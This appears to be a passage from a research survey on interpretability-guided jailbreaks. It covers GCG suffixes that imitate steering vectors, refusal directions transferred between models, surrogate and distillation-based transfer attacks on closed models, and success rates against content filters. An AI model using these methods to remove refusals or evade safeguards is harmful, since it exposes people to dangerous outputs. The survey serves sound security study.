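Tests on a model's internals can still help predict how vulnerable it is to prompts. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) compared attacks that alter a model's weights or activations with attacks through its input. The success rates of the tampering attacks helped predict the worst that input attacks could do, and fine-tuning attacks gave a conservative estimate of it. A developer can use these results to decide how worried to be about a model, but they don't give an attacker a prompt.

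### Searching for text that imitates a vector

Akar (2026) tested whether text can approximate a steering vector in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich. Akar first steered a model and recorded its activations at the template tokens between the user's text and the reply. A search program then looked for a suffix, a short string added to the end of the prompt, that would bring the unsteered model's activations as close as possible to the recorded ones.

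The program was a modified version of greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a method for finding jailbreak suffixes. GCG repeatedly swaps tokens in the suffix and normally keeps the swaps that make the model more likely to begin its reply with a particular phrase. Akar's version instead kept the swaps that brought the model's activations closer to the steered activations.

The first behaviour was answering English prompts in German. With a separate suffix for each of 30 prompts, Gemma 2 2B answered in German 86.7% of the time and Qwen3 1.7B 96.7%. On Gemma, the suffixes did about as well as the steering vector they imitated, which gave 90% when added directly at the same template tokens. Ordinary GCG, which targeted a fixed German opening, gave 36.7% on Gemma and 83.3% on Qwen3.

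German is an easy case, though, because the model will use it if a user asks. The second behaviour, answering harmful requests, is the one that matters for security. Akar used 22 requests, one from each category in a public test set, and used a HarmBench classifier to label each reply as harmful or not.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B: harmful replies | Gemma 2 2B: no refusal phrase | Qwen3 1.7B: harmful replies | Qwen3 1.7B: no refusal phrase |
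|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix imitating the vector | 27.3% | 90.9% | 40.9% | 90.9% |
| Ordinary GCG suffix | 13.6% | 36.4% | 50.0% | 100% |
| Steering directly, best result | 50.0% | 90.9% | not reported | not reported |

Without any attack, the four models Akar used gave harmful replies between 4.5% and 13.6% of the time, so the suffixes had some effect. On Gemma, they achieved about half of what direct steering did. Steering itself was weaker in Akar's experiments than in Arditi and colleagues', partly because Akar edited only the template tokens, at four layers. A suffix that imitates weak steering can be expected to have a weak effect too.

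These samples are very small. Gemma's 27.3% is 6 replies out of 22, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 13% to 48%. The two kinds of suffix differed by three replies on Gemma and two on Qwen, with a different kind ahead on each model. The results don't clearly show that knowing the refusal direction produced better jailbreaks than ordinary GCG, which doesn't use it. The first figures are also not an upper limit, since doubling the length of the search raised the imitating suffixes' success to 31.8% on Gemma and 54.5% on Qwen.

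The suffixes were much better at suppressing refusal phrases than at getting harmful answers. The gap was extreme for an earlier method that also targets the steering direction. When Akar tested it on Gemma, none of the 22 replies contained a refusal phrase, and only one was harmful.

Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026) found the same gap in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*. They searched for suffixes that would shrink the component of Llama 2 7B's activations along the refusal direction. The best suffix by phrase matching avoided refusal phrases in 91% of replies, but HarmBench's judge counted only 1% as harmful. Ablating the direction avoided refusal phrases in 98% of replies, and the judge counted 62% as harmful. The judge counted no more than 4% of replies as harmful for any suffix. The search was short, and each suffix had to work on requests it had not been fitted to, which is harder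 than Akar's task of finding one for each request. Still, counting only missing refusal phrases would have made the best suffix look nearly as effective as ablation.

Akar's results also show how much an attacker loses by being limited to real words. In one variant, the program could replace the suffix's tokens with any vectors, including ones that correspond to no word. At a lower steering strength, these artificial tokens made Gemma answer in German 96.7% of the time, compared with 53.3% for ordinary suffixes. When Akar replaced each artificial token with the nearest real one, the success rate fell to zero. This fits the picture behind the theorem, in which prompts are scattered points with gaps between them, and shows that the gaps can matter for behaviour as well as for exact matches.

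Getting close to the target state did not guarantee the behaviour either. The suffixes' distance from their targets shrank about as much for refusal as for German, but the jailbreaks worked far less often than the German suffixes did. Akar suggests that the refusal vector may have more to do with avoiding certain phrases than with giving harmful help.

A steering vector can also imitate a prompt, at least for German. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) expresses a prompt's effect as an edit to the activations by subtracting the activations without an instruction from those with it. Akar made this subtraction for the German suffixes on Gemma and used the average difference as a new steering vector, which produced German answers to 80% of the prompts.

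Theory and experiment are therefore compatible, because a prompt almost certainly can't recreate the internal state that steering produces, but it can sometimes recreate much of the behaviour. For refusals, prompts have so far matched the effect of steering only partially, in tests on small models with small samples. Successfully steering a copy of a model therefore shows that the model can be made to behave a certain way, but not whether any usable prompt would make it do the same.

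### Finding the text takes weights, too

Anyone can type a finished suffix into a chat window, but finding one by this method takes white-box access. The searches by Akar and by Cakar and colleagues both needed the steered activations as a target and the model's gradients to choose which tokens to swap. A state without access to its rival's weights could run the search only on another model and hope that the suffix also worked on the rival's.

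Akar tested this with "universal" suffixes, each fitted to many prompts at once on one model and then tried on related models. The table gives the percentage of answers that were in German and the percentage that HarmBench's classifier judged harmful. The related models were tested on the same prompts used to find the suffixes.

| Suffix found on | Behaviour | Same model, search prompts | Same model, new prompts | Relative of similar or smaller size | Larger relative |
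|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | German | 90.0 | 73.3 | 65.0 (Gemma 1.1 2B) | 5.0 (Gemma 2 9B) |
| Gemma 2 2B | Harmful answers | 45.5 | 31.8 | 9.1 (Gemma 1.1 2B) | 0.0 (Gemma 2 9B) |
| Qwen3 1.7B | German | 95.0 | 80.0 | 95.0 (Qwen2.5 1.5B) | 60.0 (Qwen3 4B) |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Harmful answers | 45.5 | 59.1 | 31.8 (Qwen2.5 1.5B) | 9.1 (Qwen3 4B) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | German | 95.0 | 96.7 | 95.0 (Llama 3.2 1B) | not tested |
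| Llama 3.2 3B | Harmful answers | 36.4 | 36.4 | 4.5 (Llama 3.2 1B) | not tested |

The jailbreak suffixes generally kept working on new requests to the same model but did much worse on other models. The success rate of the suffix from Gemma 2 2B fell from 45.5% to 0% on the 9-billion-weight version, though it reached 10% there with a different selection of requests. One Qwen suffix kept most of its effect on a larger model in the same family, with a success rate of 25% compared with 35% on the original, so suffixes sometimes transfer within a family. But a 9-billion-weight model is still small, and a rival's guarded model would usually be much larger and less closely related to any model the attacker has.

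Akar got around this problem for German by having a larger language model rewrite the Gemma suffix into readable text halfway through the search. The finished suffix worked on all 30 test prompts on the 9-billion-weight Gemma, probably because readable text can carry an instruction that any model understands, whereas the original string exploited quirks of one model. Rewriting did not improve the jailbreaks. The best rewritten suffix got harmful answers from the larger Gemma 10% of the time, no better than the best suffix without rewriting.

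## Whether a direction found in one model works inside another

Arditi and colleagues computed a separate refusal direction for each of their 13 models. If one model's direction also worked inside another, a state could study an open-weight model and learn something precise about its rival's guarded model. Several studies from 2026 found that refusal directions do carry over between models, usually with little loss. In nearly every case, though, the researchers first had to translate between the two models' activations, which they did by reading both.

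### Translating between two models

A direction is a list of numbers, and the numbers mean different things in different models. Two models' residual streams may differ in length. Even if they don't, the fourth number in one has no particular relation to the fourth number in the other, because each model develops its own coordinates during training. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared small models that had the same design, data and safety training but came from separate runs of pretraining, the first stage of training. Refusal directions from different runs were nearly perpendicular, as two random directions would be.

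The usual remedy is to learn a map. Researchers run both models on the same texts and record the activations in pairs, *x* from the source model (where they found the direction) and *y* from the target model (where they want to use it). They then look for a matrix *M* and a fixed offset *b* such that

*y* ≈ *Mx* + *b*

Most of these studies use ridge regression, which keeps prediction errors small while penalising large entries in *M*. A direction is a difference between two activations, so the offset cancels (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*). The direction *v* in the source model therefore becomes *Mv* in the target.

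In the toy model used earlier, harmful requests averaged (5, 6, 2) and harmless ones (2, 2, 2), a difference of (3, 4, 0). Suppose a second toy model has two numbers in its residual stream, and the fitted map takes (a, b, c) in the first model to (b − c, 2a + 1) in the second. The map then sends the two averages to (4, 11) and (0, 5), which differ by (4, 6). Applying *M* alone, without the added 1, to (3, 4, 0) also gives (4 − 0, 2 × 3) = (4, 6).

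With real models, researchers must also decide which layers to pair. Many pair layers at the same relative depth, such as the middle layer of each model. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small network to learn the pairing. They used 42 ordered pairs of models with 1 to 8 billion weights. Each layer corresponded to a band of neighbouring layers in the other model. Steering vectors and probes (directions used to detect something in a model's activations) transferred better with the learned pairing than with earlier methods.

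### How much of the effect carries over

*Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, by Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), reports the largest test of refusal directions. They used 11 chat models from five families, with 1 billion to 72 billion weights, which gives 110 ordered pairs of source and target. One model already refused almost nothing, so they dropped it as a target for the refusal tests.

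For each target model, they found the lowest strength at which adding the model's own refusal direction made it refuse at least half of a set of harmless requests. They then added the carried direction at the same strength and compared the effects. If the model's own direction raised refusals by 50 percentage points and the carried one raised them by 27, the recovery would be 54%. They also tested removing the direction, as an attacker would want to do, and measured how far refusals of harmful requests fell.

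| Texts used to fit the map | Recovery when adding the direction | Recovery when removing it |
|---|---|---|
| 600 school mathematics problems | 2% | 4% |
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 54% | 71% |
| The same questions, plus 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests | 102% | not reported |
| The same questions, plus 256 of each | 102% | 82% |
| The same questions, plus 256 of each from other collections | 88% | 78% |

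Adding random directions recovered at most 1% of the effect, even when the researchers sent them through the map first. So the target was responding to the particular direction, not just to a disturbance of that size.

Removal worked less well because ablation edits every layer, while the map was fitted at only one. When Armstrong and colleagues fitted a map at every layer and removed a separate carried direction from each, the targets refused 9% of harmful requests on average, down from 86%. Removing the targets' own layer-by-layer directions reduced refusals to 8%. The carried directions failed on some models. For example, a small Qwen model still refused 40% of harmful requests after they were removed, compared with 6% after its own directions were removed.

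Model size made little difference. A direction from a Llama model with 1 billion weights steered one with 70 billion 101% as strongly as the larger model's own direction did. The largest open-weight models are far bigger than that, and nobody outside the leading companies can run this test on those companies' closed models. Still, the results give no reason to expect a guarded model to lack a matching direction just because it is larger than the attacker's.

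### Why a few harmful requests matter so much

Armstrong and colleagues attribute the results in the table to what the training texts cover. A map can learn how two models correspond only along directions in which its training texts differ. Mathematics problems hardly vary in harmfulness, so they provide almost no evidence about where the map should send the refusal direction, and the penalty on large entries then pulls the estimate towards zero.

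For a single direction, ridge regression keeps a share *s*/(*s* + λ) of the true correspondence, where *s* is the spread of the training activations along that direction (the sum of their squared distances from the average) and λ is the strength of the penalty. If λ is 1, ridge regression keeps 99% of the correspondence when *s* is 99, half when *s* is 1, and none when *s* is 0.

A real refusal direction has components along many such directions. Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a coverage score *c*, which is the length of the direction after this shrinking divided by its original length. They prove that if two models correspond linearly on the relevant texts, the angle θ between the expected carried direction and the target's own satisfies

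sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − *c*²)

where κ is a number, never less than 1, that depends on the pair of models. In the best case, κ = 1, the average score for ordinary questions (0.88) allows an error of up to 28 degrees. Adding the full set of harmful and harmless requests raises the score to 0.995, which allows less than 6 degrees. Most pairs will have a larger κ and a looser limit.

The score also tracked the results of 3,500 runs with refusal directions. Runs scoring at least 0.95 recovered 99% of the effect on average, and runs scoring below 0.8 recovered 4%. But the score did not show which of two models would be the better source when both used the same texts.

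Sadeghi and Becker's results suggest that the ability to detect a concept transfers between models better than the ability to steer a model with it, at least when the mapping is learned from neutral text. They fitted maps between three models on text unrelated to the concepts they were testing. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance performance. Transferred steering directions, which an attacker would want, kept less of their effect than the probes did in 11 of 12 comparisons, but only three of the 12 were clear enough to classify under the rules they had set in advance.

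### A case where transfer failed its controls

Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, got a more discouraging result. Syed fine-tuned four models with 1 to 3 billion weights on insecure code, after which they often put code into answers to questions unrelated to programming. Each model had a direction that accounted for much of this behavior. For example, subtracting Llama's own direction cut such answers from 83 to 32 out of 115, while subtracting random vectors of the same length had little effect.

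Syed then carried the directions between models. In 6 of 12 ordered pairs, the carried direction reduced the unwanted code substantially, by 13 to 46 answers. But in all six, a random vector of the same length had at least half the effect, so the reduction could not be attributed to the carried direction. Random vectors matched in length to Llama's own direction had no such effect, which suggests that the carried vectors were long enough to disrupt the model whatever their direction.

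Syed's maps were probably poor. Syed fitted them on 115 prompts, at each model's last layer. Maps that Armstrong and colleagues fitted on 600 varied questions explained 27% of the variation in the target model's activations at middle depth but only 3% at the last layer. Syed also studied a side effect of fine-tuning rather than refusal. The experiment doesn't refute the later finding about refusal directions, but it does show that a change in behaviour is weak evidence of transfer unless random directions fail to produce the same change.

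### Whether the map invents the direction

A random control cannot rule out every problem. Ridge regression fits the map to the target's activations, which vary strongly along the target's refusal direction if the texts include both harmful and harmless requests. The map may then turn almost any source direction towards the refusal direction. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, found that random source directions passed through a ridge map could have a similarity of up to 0.515 to the target's refusal direction, where 1 means identical.

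They therefore repeated the test with a rotation, which keeps every length and angle in the activation space and so cannot build a refusal direction out of something else. When they fitted the rotation on mismatched pairs, with each model reading different texts, a harm detector transferred through it did worse than chance.

Bosco and Srinivasan also chose targets that work quite differently from the source. Transformers use attention to move information between tokens, whereas Mamba models pass a running summary from one token to the next. RWKV-6 uses another kind of running summary, and Zamba2 mixes Mamba layers with attention. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded after the researchers removed a direction taken from a transformer and rotated into the target's space.

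| Target | Source | No edit | Rotated refusal direction removed | Rotated random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba | Llama | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| Falcon-Mamba | Mistral | 10.5% | 45.0% | 9.5% |
| RWKV-6 | Llama | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2, Mamba layers | Llama | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2, attention layers | Llama | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

Removing Falcon-Mamba's own direction succeeded 41.5% of the time, so the rotated directions did just as well. The evidence for RWKV-6 is weaker, since a random direction alone got a third of the harmful requests through. Rotating a direction the other way, from Falcon-Mamba into the transformer Mistral, appeared to succeed 92.5% of the time, but only 3% of the replies were coherent, so Bosco and Srinivasan rightly did not count it as a success.

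Chang and colleagues ran the best-controlled version of this test in an appendix. Their 12 models came from three pretraining runs on the same data, with four versions of each run that differed only in the order of examples during later training. On average, removing a model's own refusal direction raised the share of plainly harmful requests it answered from 26% to 94%. The table shows how much of that rise directions from other models produced.

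| Direction removed from the target | Share of the rise from the target's own direction |
|---|---|
| From another version of the same pretraining run, unrotated | 1.01 |
| From a different pretraining run, unrotated | 0.00 |
| From a different pretraining run, rotated | 0.90 |
| From a different pretraining run, rotated with a map fitted on mismatched texts | 0.04 |

The rotated direction met the researchers' preset standard in 11 of the 12 models. About half of the paired activations used to fit the rotation came from chat-template tokens, which are the same in every prompt. Without those tokens, the rotation aligned poorly for the models from one run, so the match may partly depend on the template. Chang and colleagues conclude that a rotation can transfer the direction to another model, but they do not conclude that it becomes the target's own direction.

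### What a carried direction is worth to an attacker

These experiments make it likely that a rival's model has a refusal direction much like those in open-weight models. The state in the opening example still couldn't use it. To fit a map, the state would have to read the target's activations for hundreds or thousands of texts, and the rival's interface returns only text. Without the map, the state has a direction in the wrong coordinates, which was useless in Chang and colleagues' experiment.

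Even if a spy obtained the right coordinates, the state couldn't apply the direction without write access to the rival's servers. Sudakov and colleagues' method doesn't remove that requirement. Their map predicts one model's activations from another's, so someone who had recorded enough of a rival's activations to train the map could estimate new ones without running the rival's model, but the estimates wouldn't change what that model does.

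An attacker who can read and change the target's activations, for example in a stolen copy, doesn't need a direction carried over from another model. Armstrong and colleagues computed the target's own refusal direction from the same 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests they had added to the map. The target's own direction recovered 97% of the full effect and the carried direction 103%, a difference well within the uncertainty. They note that a carried direction requires white-box access and that "anyone with that access can also find the direction in the target directly". Bosco and Srinivasan likewise argue that an attacker limited to a deployed model's interface would lack what their method requires, though they expect the method to help people strip refusals from open-weight models with unusual designs.

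Carrying a direction over from another model does save effort for some other tools. Armstrong and colleagues' direction for picking out correct answers needs labelled examples, and using a carried version saved about 25 of them on one set of science questions. In Bosco and Srinivasan's tests, a carried harm detector caught 74% of an unfamiliar kind of harmful request, while one built in the target model from the same few labels caught 63%. These savings mostly help developers, who have full access to their models and may be short of labels.

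The models in the first row of Chang and colleagues' table needed no map. They came from the same pretraining run and kept the same coordinates, so a direction from one worked in another without anyone reading the second model's activations. An attacker who had an earlier version of the rival's model, or an open-weight model it was built on, might therefore already know roughly where the current version's refusal direction lies. But the test changed only the order of training examples, and a real update would usually change much more.

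Knowledge of where in a model to look for a direction carries over most easily, though even that needs checking. Armstrong and colleagues could steer refusals from the middle layer in nearly all their targets, but the 72-billion-weight Qwen model's own direction had no effect until three-quarters of the way through its layers. Bosco and Srinivasan got usable directions from what each layer was about to add to the residual stream, and much worse ones from the stream itself. A state that later stole its rival's weights could use these findings to narrow its search somewhat.

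Without access to a rival model's internals, an attacker can only send the model text. If two models represent refusal in similar ways, an input that suppresses refusal in one might also suppress it in the other, but this isn't guaranteed. Chang and colleagues found that models from different pretraining runs were vulnerable to noticeably different jailbreak prompts.

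## Attacks built on an open model and sent to a closed one

A state that can only send text to its rival's model can still use white-box tools to write that text. It uses the activations and gradients of an open-weight surrogate to search for an input that gets past the surrogate's refusals, and it doesn't need to contact the rival's model until it sends the finished input.

### Gradient-built suffixes

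*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) showed that such attacks could work on commercial chatbots. It introduced GCG, the search for jailbreak suffixes that Akar later adapted. With a 20-token suffix and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are two million ways to change a single token, too many to test at every step. GCG chooses which changes to test using the model's gradients, which an outsider could not have computed for ChatGPT itself.

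Zou and colleagues looked for suffixes that worked for many harmful requests and on several open models at once, because a suffix that relied on a quirk of one model would be unlikely to transfer. Success rates reached 84% against OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% against Google's PaLM-2, but only 2.1% against Anthropic's Claude. They suggest that the GPT models did so badly partly because one of the open models, Vicuna, was trained on ChatGPT's answers and so had learned to imitate one of the targets.

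These suffixes do much worse on more recent models. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2026) found that transferred GCG suffixes got harmful answers from GPT-4.1 31% of the time, compared with 16% for plain requests, and never got them from GPT-5. The suffixes are also easy to detect because they usually look like gibberish. In another of the paper's tests, a filter that rejects improbable strings of text cut GCG's success rate on the smaller Vicuna model from 74% to zero.

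Even on open models, suffixes that transfer are hard to find. Arditi and colleagues made 100 suffixes on a small Qwen model and picked one that worked on many kinds of requests, but they had trouble finding any that also worked on other models. Akar's jailbreak suffixes mostly failed on larger models from the same families as the ones they were made on.

### What interpretability adds

GCG doesn't use information about how a model represents refusal, so interpretability might improve the search by giving it a better objective. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) offers some support for this. Suffixes were more likely to transfer the more they pushed activations away from the refusal direction. They were also more likely to transfer if they changed activations in other directions, so the refusal direction is only part of the explanation.

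*Safety Targeted Embedding Exploit via Refinement* (Cahyono, 2026) presents an attack called STEER. It first has a language model paraphrase a harmful request in milder words. It then uses a surrogate's gradients to find the words that push activations furthest along the refusal direction, and translates those words into other languages. Safety training is mostly in English, so the translated words are less likely to trigger a refusal.

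Cahyono built prompts on six open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion weights and sent them unchanged to an OpenAI model. On average, STEER succeeded 35.5% of the time, GCG 29.3%, and a method that translates randomly chosen words 13.9%. It is unclear which model was the target, because the abstract and results table name GPT-4o-mini while the text names GPT-4o, a larger model. Both date from 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to current systems.

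STEER's lead over random translation may not come from the refusal direction alone. Both methods translate words, and only STEER uses the direction to choose them, but STEER also includes a paraphrasing step, and the paper mentions nothing similar for the other methods. When Cahyono left out the paraphrase, STEER's success on the open models fell by an average of 26 percentage points, and it did worse than random translation in 14 of 18 comparisons. If the other methods were tested without paraphrasing, much of STEER's advantage may come from milder wording, which anyone can try through an ordinary interface.

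*Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (Dumitrescu, Lek and colleagues, 2026) made a clearer comparison and used newer targets. The attack uses "safety neurons", the small share of a model's units whose activity best distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. The surrogate, LLaDA, writes by filling in blanks in any order instead of from left to right. As LLaDA fills in the blanks in a jailbreak prompt, the attack favours words that keep the safety neurons' activity low. The table gives success rates on 100 requests for three versions of the attack.

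| Target | Explicit wording, no guidance | Euphemisms, no guidance | Euphemisms with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 6% | 43% | 86% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50% | 88% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (closed) | 23% | 53% | 84% |

The euphemisms and the guidance each added about 30 percentage points on Gemini. This is better evidence than STEER's that a signal from inside one model can help an attacker get past another model's refusals.

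The full attack also worked on other closed models. On the larger of two sets of requests, it succeeded 71% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 70% on GPT-5.4 Nano and 52% on Claude 4.5 Haiku. On the smaller set, the rates were 68%, 57% and 32%. All three are their makers' lighter, cheaper models. The attack had five tries at each request and counted as a success if any of them worked. Dumitrescu and colleagues did not report how the unguided versions of the attack did on these three models, so the rates don't show how much the guidance contributed.

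Attackers can get similar results without looking inside any model. Dumitrescu and colleagues compared their interpretability-guided attack with Puzzler, which hides a request in game-like clues. Across four models, their attack had an average success rate of 89.2%, compared with 87.6% for Puzzler, though the Puzzler figures came from another team's experiments. In that comparison, interpretability helped keep the attack secret more than it raised the success rate, because the prompts were prepared offline instead of being adapted to the target's replies as Puzzler's are.

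Improving the search can help as much as interpretability does. *Guiding not Forcing* (2025) removed two unnecessary constraints from GCG's search. With an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 as the surrogate, this raised average transfer from 18.4% to 50.3%. That gain is about as large as the one from safety neurons on Gemini, although the targets and tests were different.

### When the surrogate shares the target's base model

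The main study by Chang and colleagues also shows how much an attacker's choice of surrogate can matter. They started with 75 base models, three pretrained separately on each of 25 collections of training data. They then gave each base model the same further training, including safety training, twice, changing only the order of the examples. This produced 150 models with a billion weights each. They sampled 20 replies from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and recorded how often each model complied.

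| Comparison between two models | Same pretraining run | Same data, different run | Different data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the prompts' success rates | 0.984 | 0.811 | 0.779 |
| A prompt that works at least 90% of the time on one also does on the other | 75% | 61% | 59% |
| The best of 91 attack templates on one is also the best on the other | 67% | 27% | not reported |
| A template's lead of 10 to 20 points over another is reversed | 2% | 25% | 27% |

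A template here is a reusable text that an attacker can wrap around any harmful request. Two models from the same pretraining run had nearly the same weaknesses. Changing only the pretraining run produced most of the difference in weaknesses, and changing the data as well added little.

Prompts transfer between runs better than the 27% figure suggests. Chang and colleagues also took the tenth of prompts that worked best on one model and tried them on a model from a different run. They worked 93% as often on the second model as on the first, compared with 99% when both models came from the same run. An attacker who can try a dozen strong prompts therefore loses little by using an unrelated surrogate, but one who expects to be caught after the first attempt loses more, because the surrogate poorly predicts which prompt will work best.

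An attacker without the weights couldn't rebuild a faithful surrogate of a rival's model even from its full training recipe, at least if what Chang and colleagues found holds for larger models. They repeated one pretraining run twice with the same data, code and random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. Tiny differences in how the hardware carried out the calculations still produced different models. The two repeats' patterns of weaknesses correlated with the original's at only 0.839 and 0.842, slightly above the figure for an ordinary separate run.

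It is uncertain whether this holds for a rival's commercial model. The pattern also appeared in models with 150 million and 300 million weights, but nobody has repeated the test at the size of a commercial model. All the models tested had the same basic design and very similar later training, whereas a rival would use its own methods.

A company or a government may fine-tune an open-weight model on private data and keep the result to itself. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested attacks on such models by an attacker who had the open model and knew that the target came from it, but could not query the target. They took eight open chat models, each with 7 to 13 billion weights, and fine-tuned each one on five ordinary tasks, such as coding and mathematics.

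The attack relies on a probe that uses the open model's activations to predict whether a jailbreak will survive fine-tuning. To train the probe, the attacker fine-tunes some copies of the open model and notes which jailbreaks still work on them. The search then favours prompts that the probe predicts will survive. Attacks built this way worked on 63% to 89% of requests to the fine-tuned targets, depending on the model family, compared with 9% to 40% for ordinary GCG suffixes built on the same open models.

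The two attacks in that comparison use different search methods, so the probe may not account for all of the gap. Tan and colleagues therefore also compared attacks that use the same kind of search, on the five models fine-tuned from the 7-billion-weight Llama 2.

| Kind of search | Built on the target itself, no probe | Built on the open model, no probe | Built on the open model, with the probe |
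|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | 46–50% | 21–27% | 52–65% |
| Random edits to the text | 12–19% | 2–9% | 66–78% |

Guidance from the probe at least doubled the success rate with both kinds of search. Attackers who used it without the target's weights even did better than unguided attackers who had them. This result is the strongest evidence that interpretability can help against a model whose weights the attacker lacks, though in this case the attacker had an earlier version of the target. The advantage was smaller on models with weaker safeguards. Against models fine-tuned from a DeepSeek model, unguided search succeeded 79% of the time and guided search 89%.

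The targets were also quite close to their base models. When Tan and colleagues added another round of training based on human feedback, the guided attack still worked on 54% to 76% of requests. A rival that retrained an open model much more heavily might resist the attack better, but the results suggest that keeping only the fine-tuned weights secret gives limited protection.

An attacker who doesn't know which base model a rival used may be able to find out through the interface. Chang and colleagues used the jailbreak prompts' success rates on each model as that model's fingerprint. By comparing fingerprints, they matched each of the 75 models in one set to the model in a second set that came from the same pretraining run. With only 50 randomly chosen prompts, the matches were right 98% of the time.

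At 20 replies per prompt, this would take a thousand messages, all of them attempted jailbreaks, so the rival might notice. The test also covered only models that had gone through the same later training in a different order. A real target would have gone through different training, which could make the fingerprint harder to recognize. If the rival had pretrained its own model and kept the weights secret, the attacker would have no surrogate from the same pretraining run.

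### Making a surrogate more like its target

An attacker who has no model closely related to the target can try to make a surrogate more similar to it. Angell, Brinkmann and He (*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, 2025) first tested whether similarity matters. They used 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with half a billion to 70 billion weights. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 inputs, and sampled ten replies to each input from each model.

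To measure similarity, they ran 10,000 harmless prompts through every model. For each prompt, they listed the 100 other prompts whose activations were closest to it. The similarity score is the number of these neighbours that two models share, divided by the number that appear on at least one model's lists. If every pair of lists shared 60 prompts, each pair would contain 140 different prompts, and the score would be 60/140, or 0.43. The two models can use different coordinates because the score compares only which prompts are close together.

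Angell and colleagues then looked at all 380 pairs of source and target models. The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on the source predicted whether it would work on the target. Some dissimilar pairs also showed strong transfer, but no highly similar pair showed weak transfer. The relationship was stronger among models with at least 14 billion weights.

An attacker can't calculate the score for a closed model, because that requires the model's activations, but may still be able to raise it. Angell and colleagues distilled a target model by training a surrogate to imitate its answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They mixed some of the surrogate's own refusals into the training data so that the surrogate would keep its safeguards, and they never asked the target anything harmful.

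The test used three pairs of models from different families. When a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model learned from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, their similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In the other two pairs, it rose by 0.10 to 0.12. These are large changes, since few of the original pairs scored above 0.5. Most of the increase came early in training, so an attacker might need fewer than 52,000 answers.

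Distillation also made jailbreaks transfer better in all three pairs, whether the count included only the strongest jailbreaks or weaker ones too. The improvement appeared both for the existing collection of jailbreaks and for new GCG suffixes built on the surrogates. Angell and colleagues show the gains in charts and give no single overall figure.

Interpretability played a small part in making the new suffixes. The researchers removed the refusal direction from each surrogate to get a harmful answer, then searched for a suffix that would make the unedited surrogate give that answer. They used the same method before and after distillation, so the improvement came from the surrogate being more similar to the target, not from the use of the refusal direction.

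This may be the most useful of these findings for a state with access only to a chat interface. A rival that watches for jailbreak attempts could easily overlook a stream of harmless questions, although it might also be watching for large distillation campaigns, which use the same kind of data. The evidence comes from only three pairs, and all the targets were open-weight models with at most 27 billion weights.

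There is probably also a limit to how close distillation can bring two models. It had almost no effect on similarity within a model family. Chang and colleagues found that a model's weaknesses depend mostly on its pretraining run, which also suggests a limit, because this kind of distillation comes after pretraining.

### Attacks on defended systems

Lian and colleagues compared several attacks on two closed models. Their own method searches for a short, natural-sounding addition to a request. It counts any reply with the intended meaning as a success, whereas GCG optimizes for one exact opening phrase. The results show how a strong surrogate attack fares against a defended system, but they don't measure the value of interpretability, because the "semantic representation" in the method's name refers to the reply's meaning rather than to activations.

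The improved version of the attack uses Vicuna as its surrogate. Its success rate averaged 99.7% across 26 open-weight models but was much lower on the closed ones.

| Attack | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 16.33% | 0% |
| Transferred GCG suffix | 31.33% | 0% |
| TAP, which needs no surrogate | 43.33% | 0% |
| Semantic representation attack, original version | 44.33% | 1.67% |
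| Semantic representation attack, improved version | 46.67% | 18.67% |

GPT-4.1 answered some of the requests without any attack, so the improved version added about 30 percentage points. That was only three points more than TAP, which uses another language model to keep rewriting the request. On GPT-5, the surrogate attack had a clear advantage, because TAP and the other existing methods never succeeded.

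Lian and colleagues attribute much of the fall to a separate content filter on the service they used to access the models. They write that the model had often begun a harmful reply before the filter stopped it. But the block notice they reproduce gives the prompt as the reason, so in some cases the model may never have begun to answer. The success rates therefore measure the whole service, and don't show how well GPT-5 would have resisted without the filter.

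A filter of this kind is a particular problem for surrogate attacks. The attacker can practise on a model that resembles the target, but has no copy of the filter and may learn nothing about it before sending the first message. Angell and colleagues recommend such external safeguards because a surrogate can pick up the target model's weaknesses through distillation.

The success rates of 70% on GPT-5.4 Nano and 18.67% on the earlier GPT-5 don't show whether OpenAI's models have become easier or harder to attack this way. Nano is a much smaller model, and Dumitrescu and colleagues used different requests, a different judge and five tries per request.

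## What attackers achieve through the ordinary interface alone

An attacker needs some model's weights to search for suffixes with gradients or to write prompts that avoid activating safety neurons. Many other attacks don't require access to any weights. The attacker sends text, reads the reply and tries again, usually with another language model writing the prompts. Interpretability research makes a model whose weights are guarded less safe only if it improves on what these attacks already achieve.

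### Automated jailbreaks

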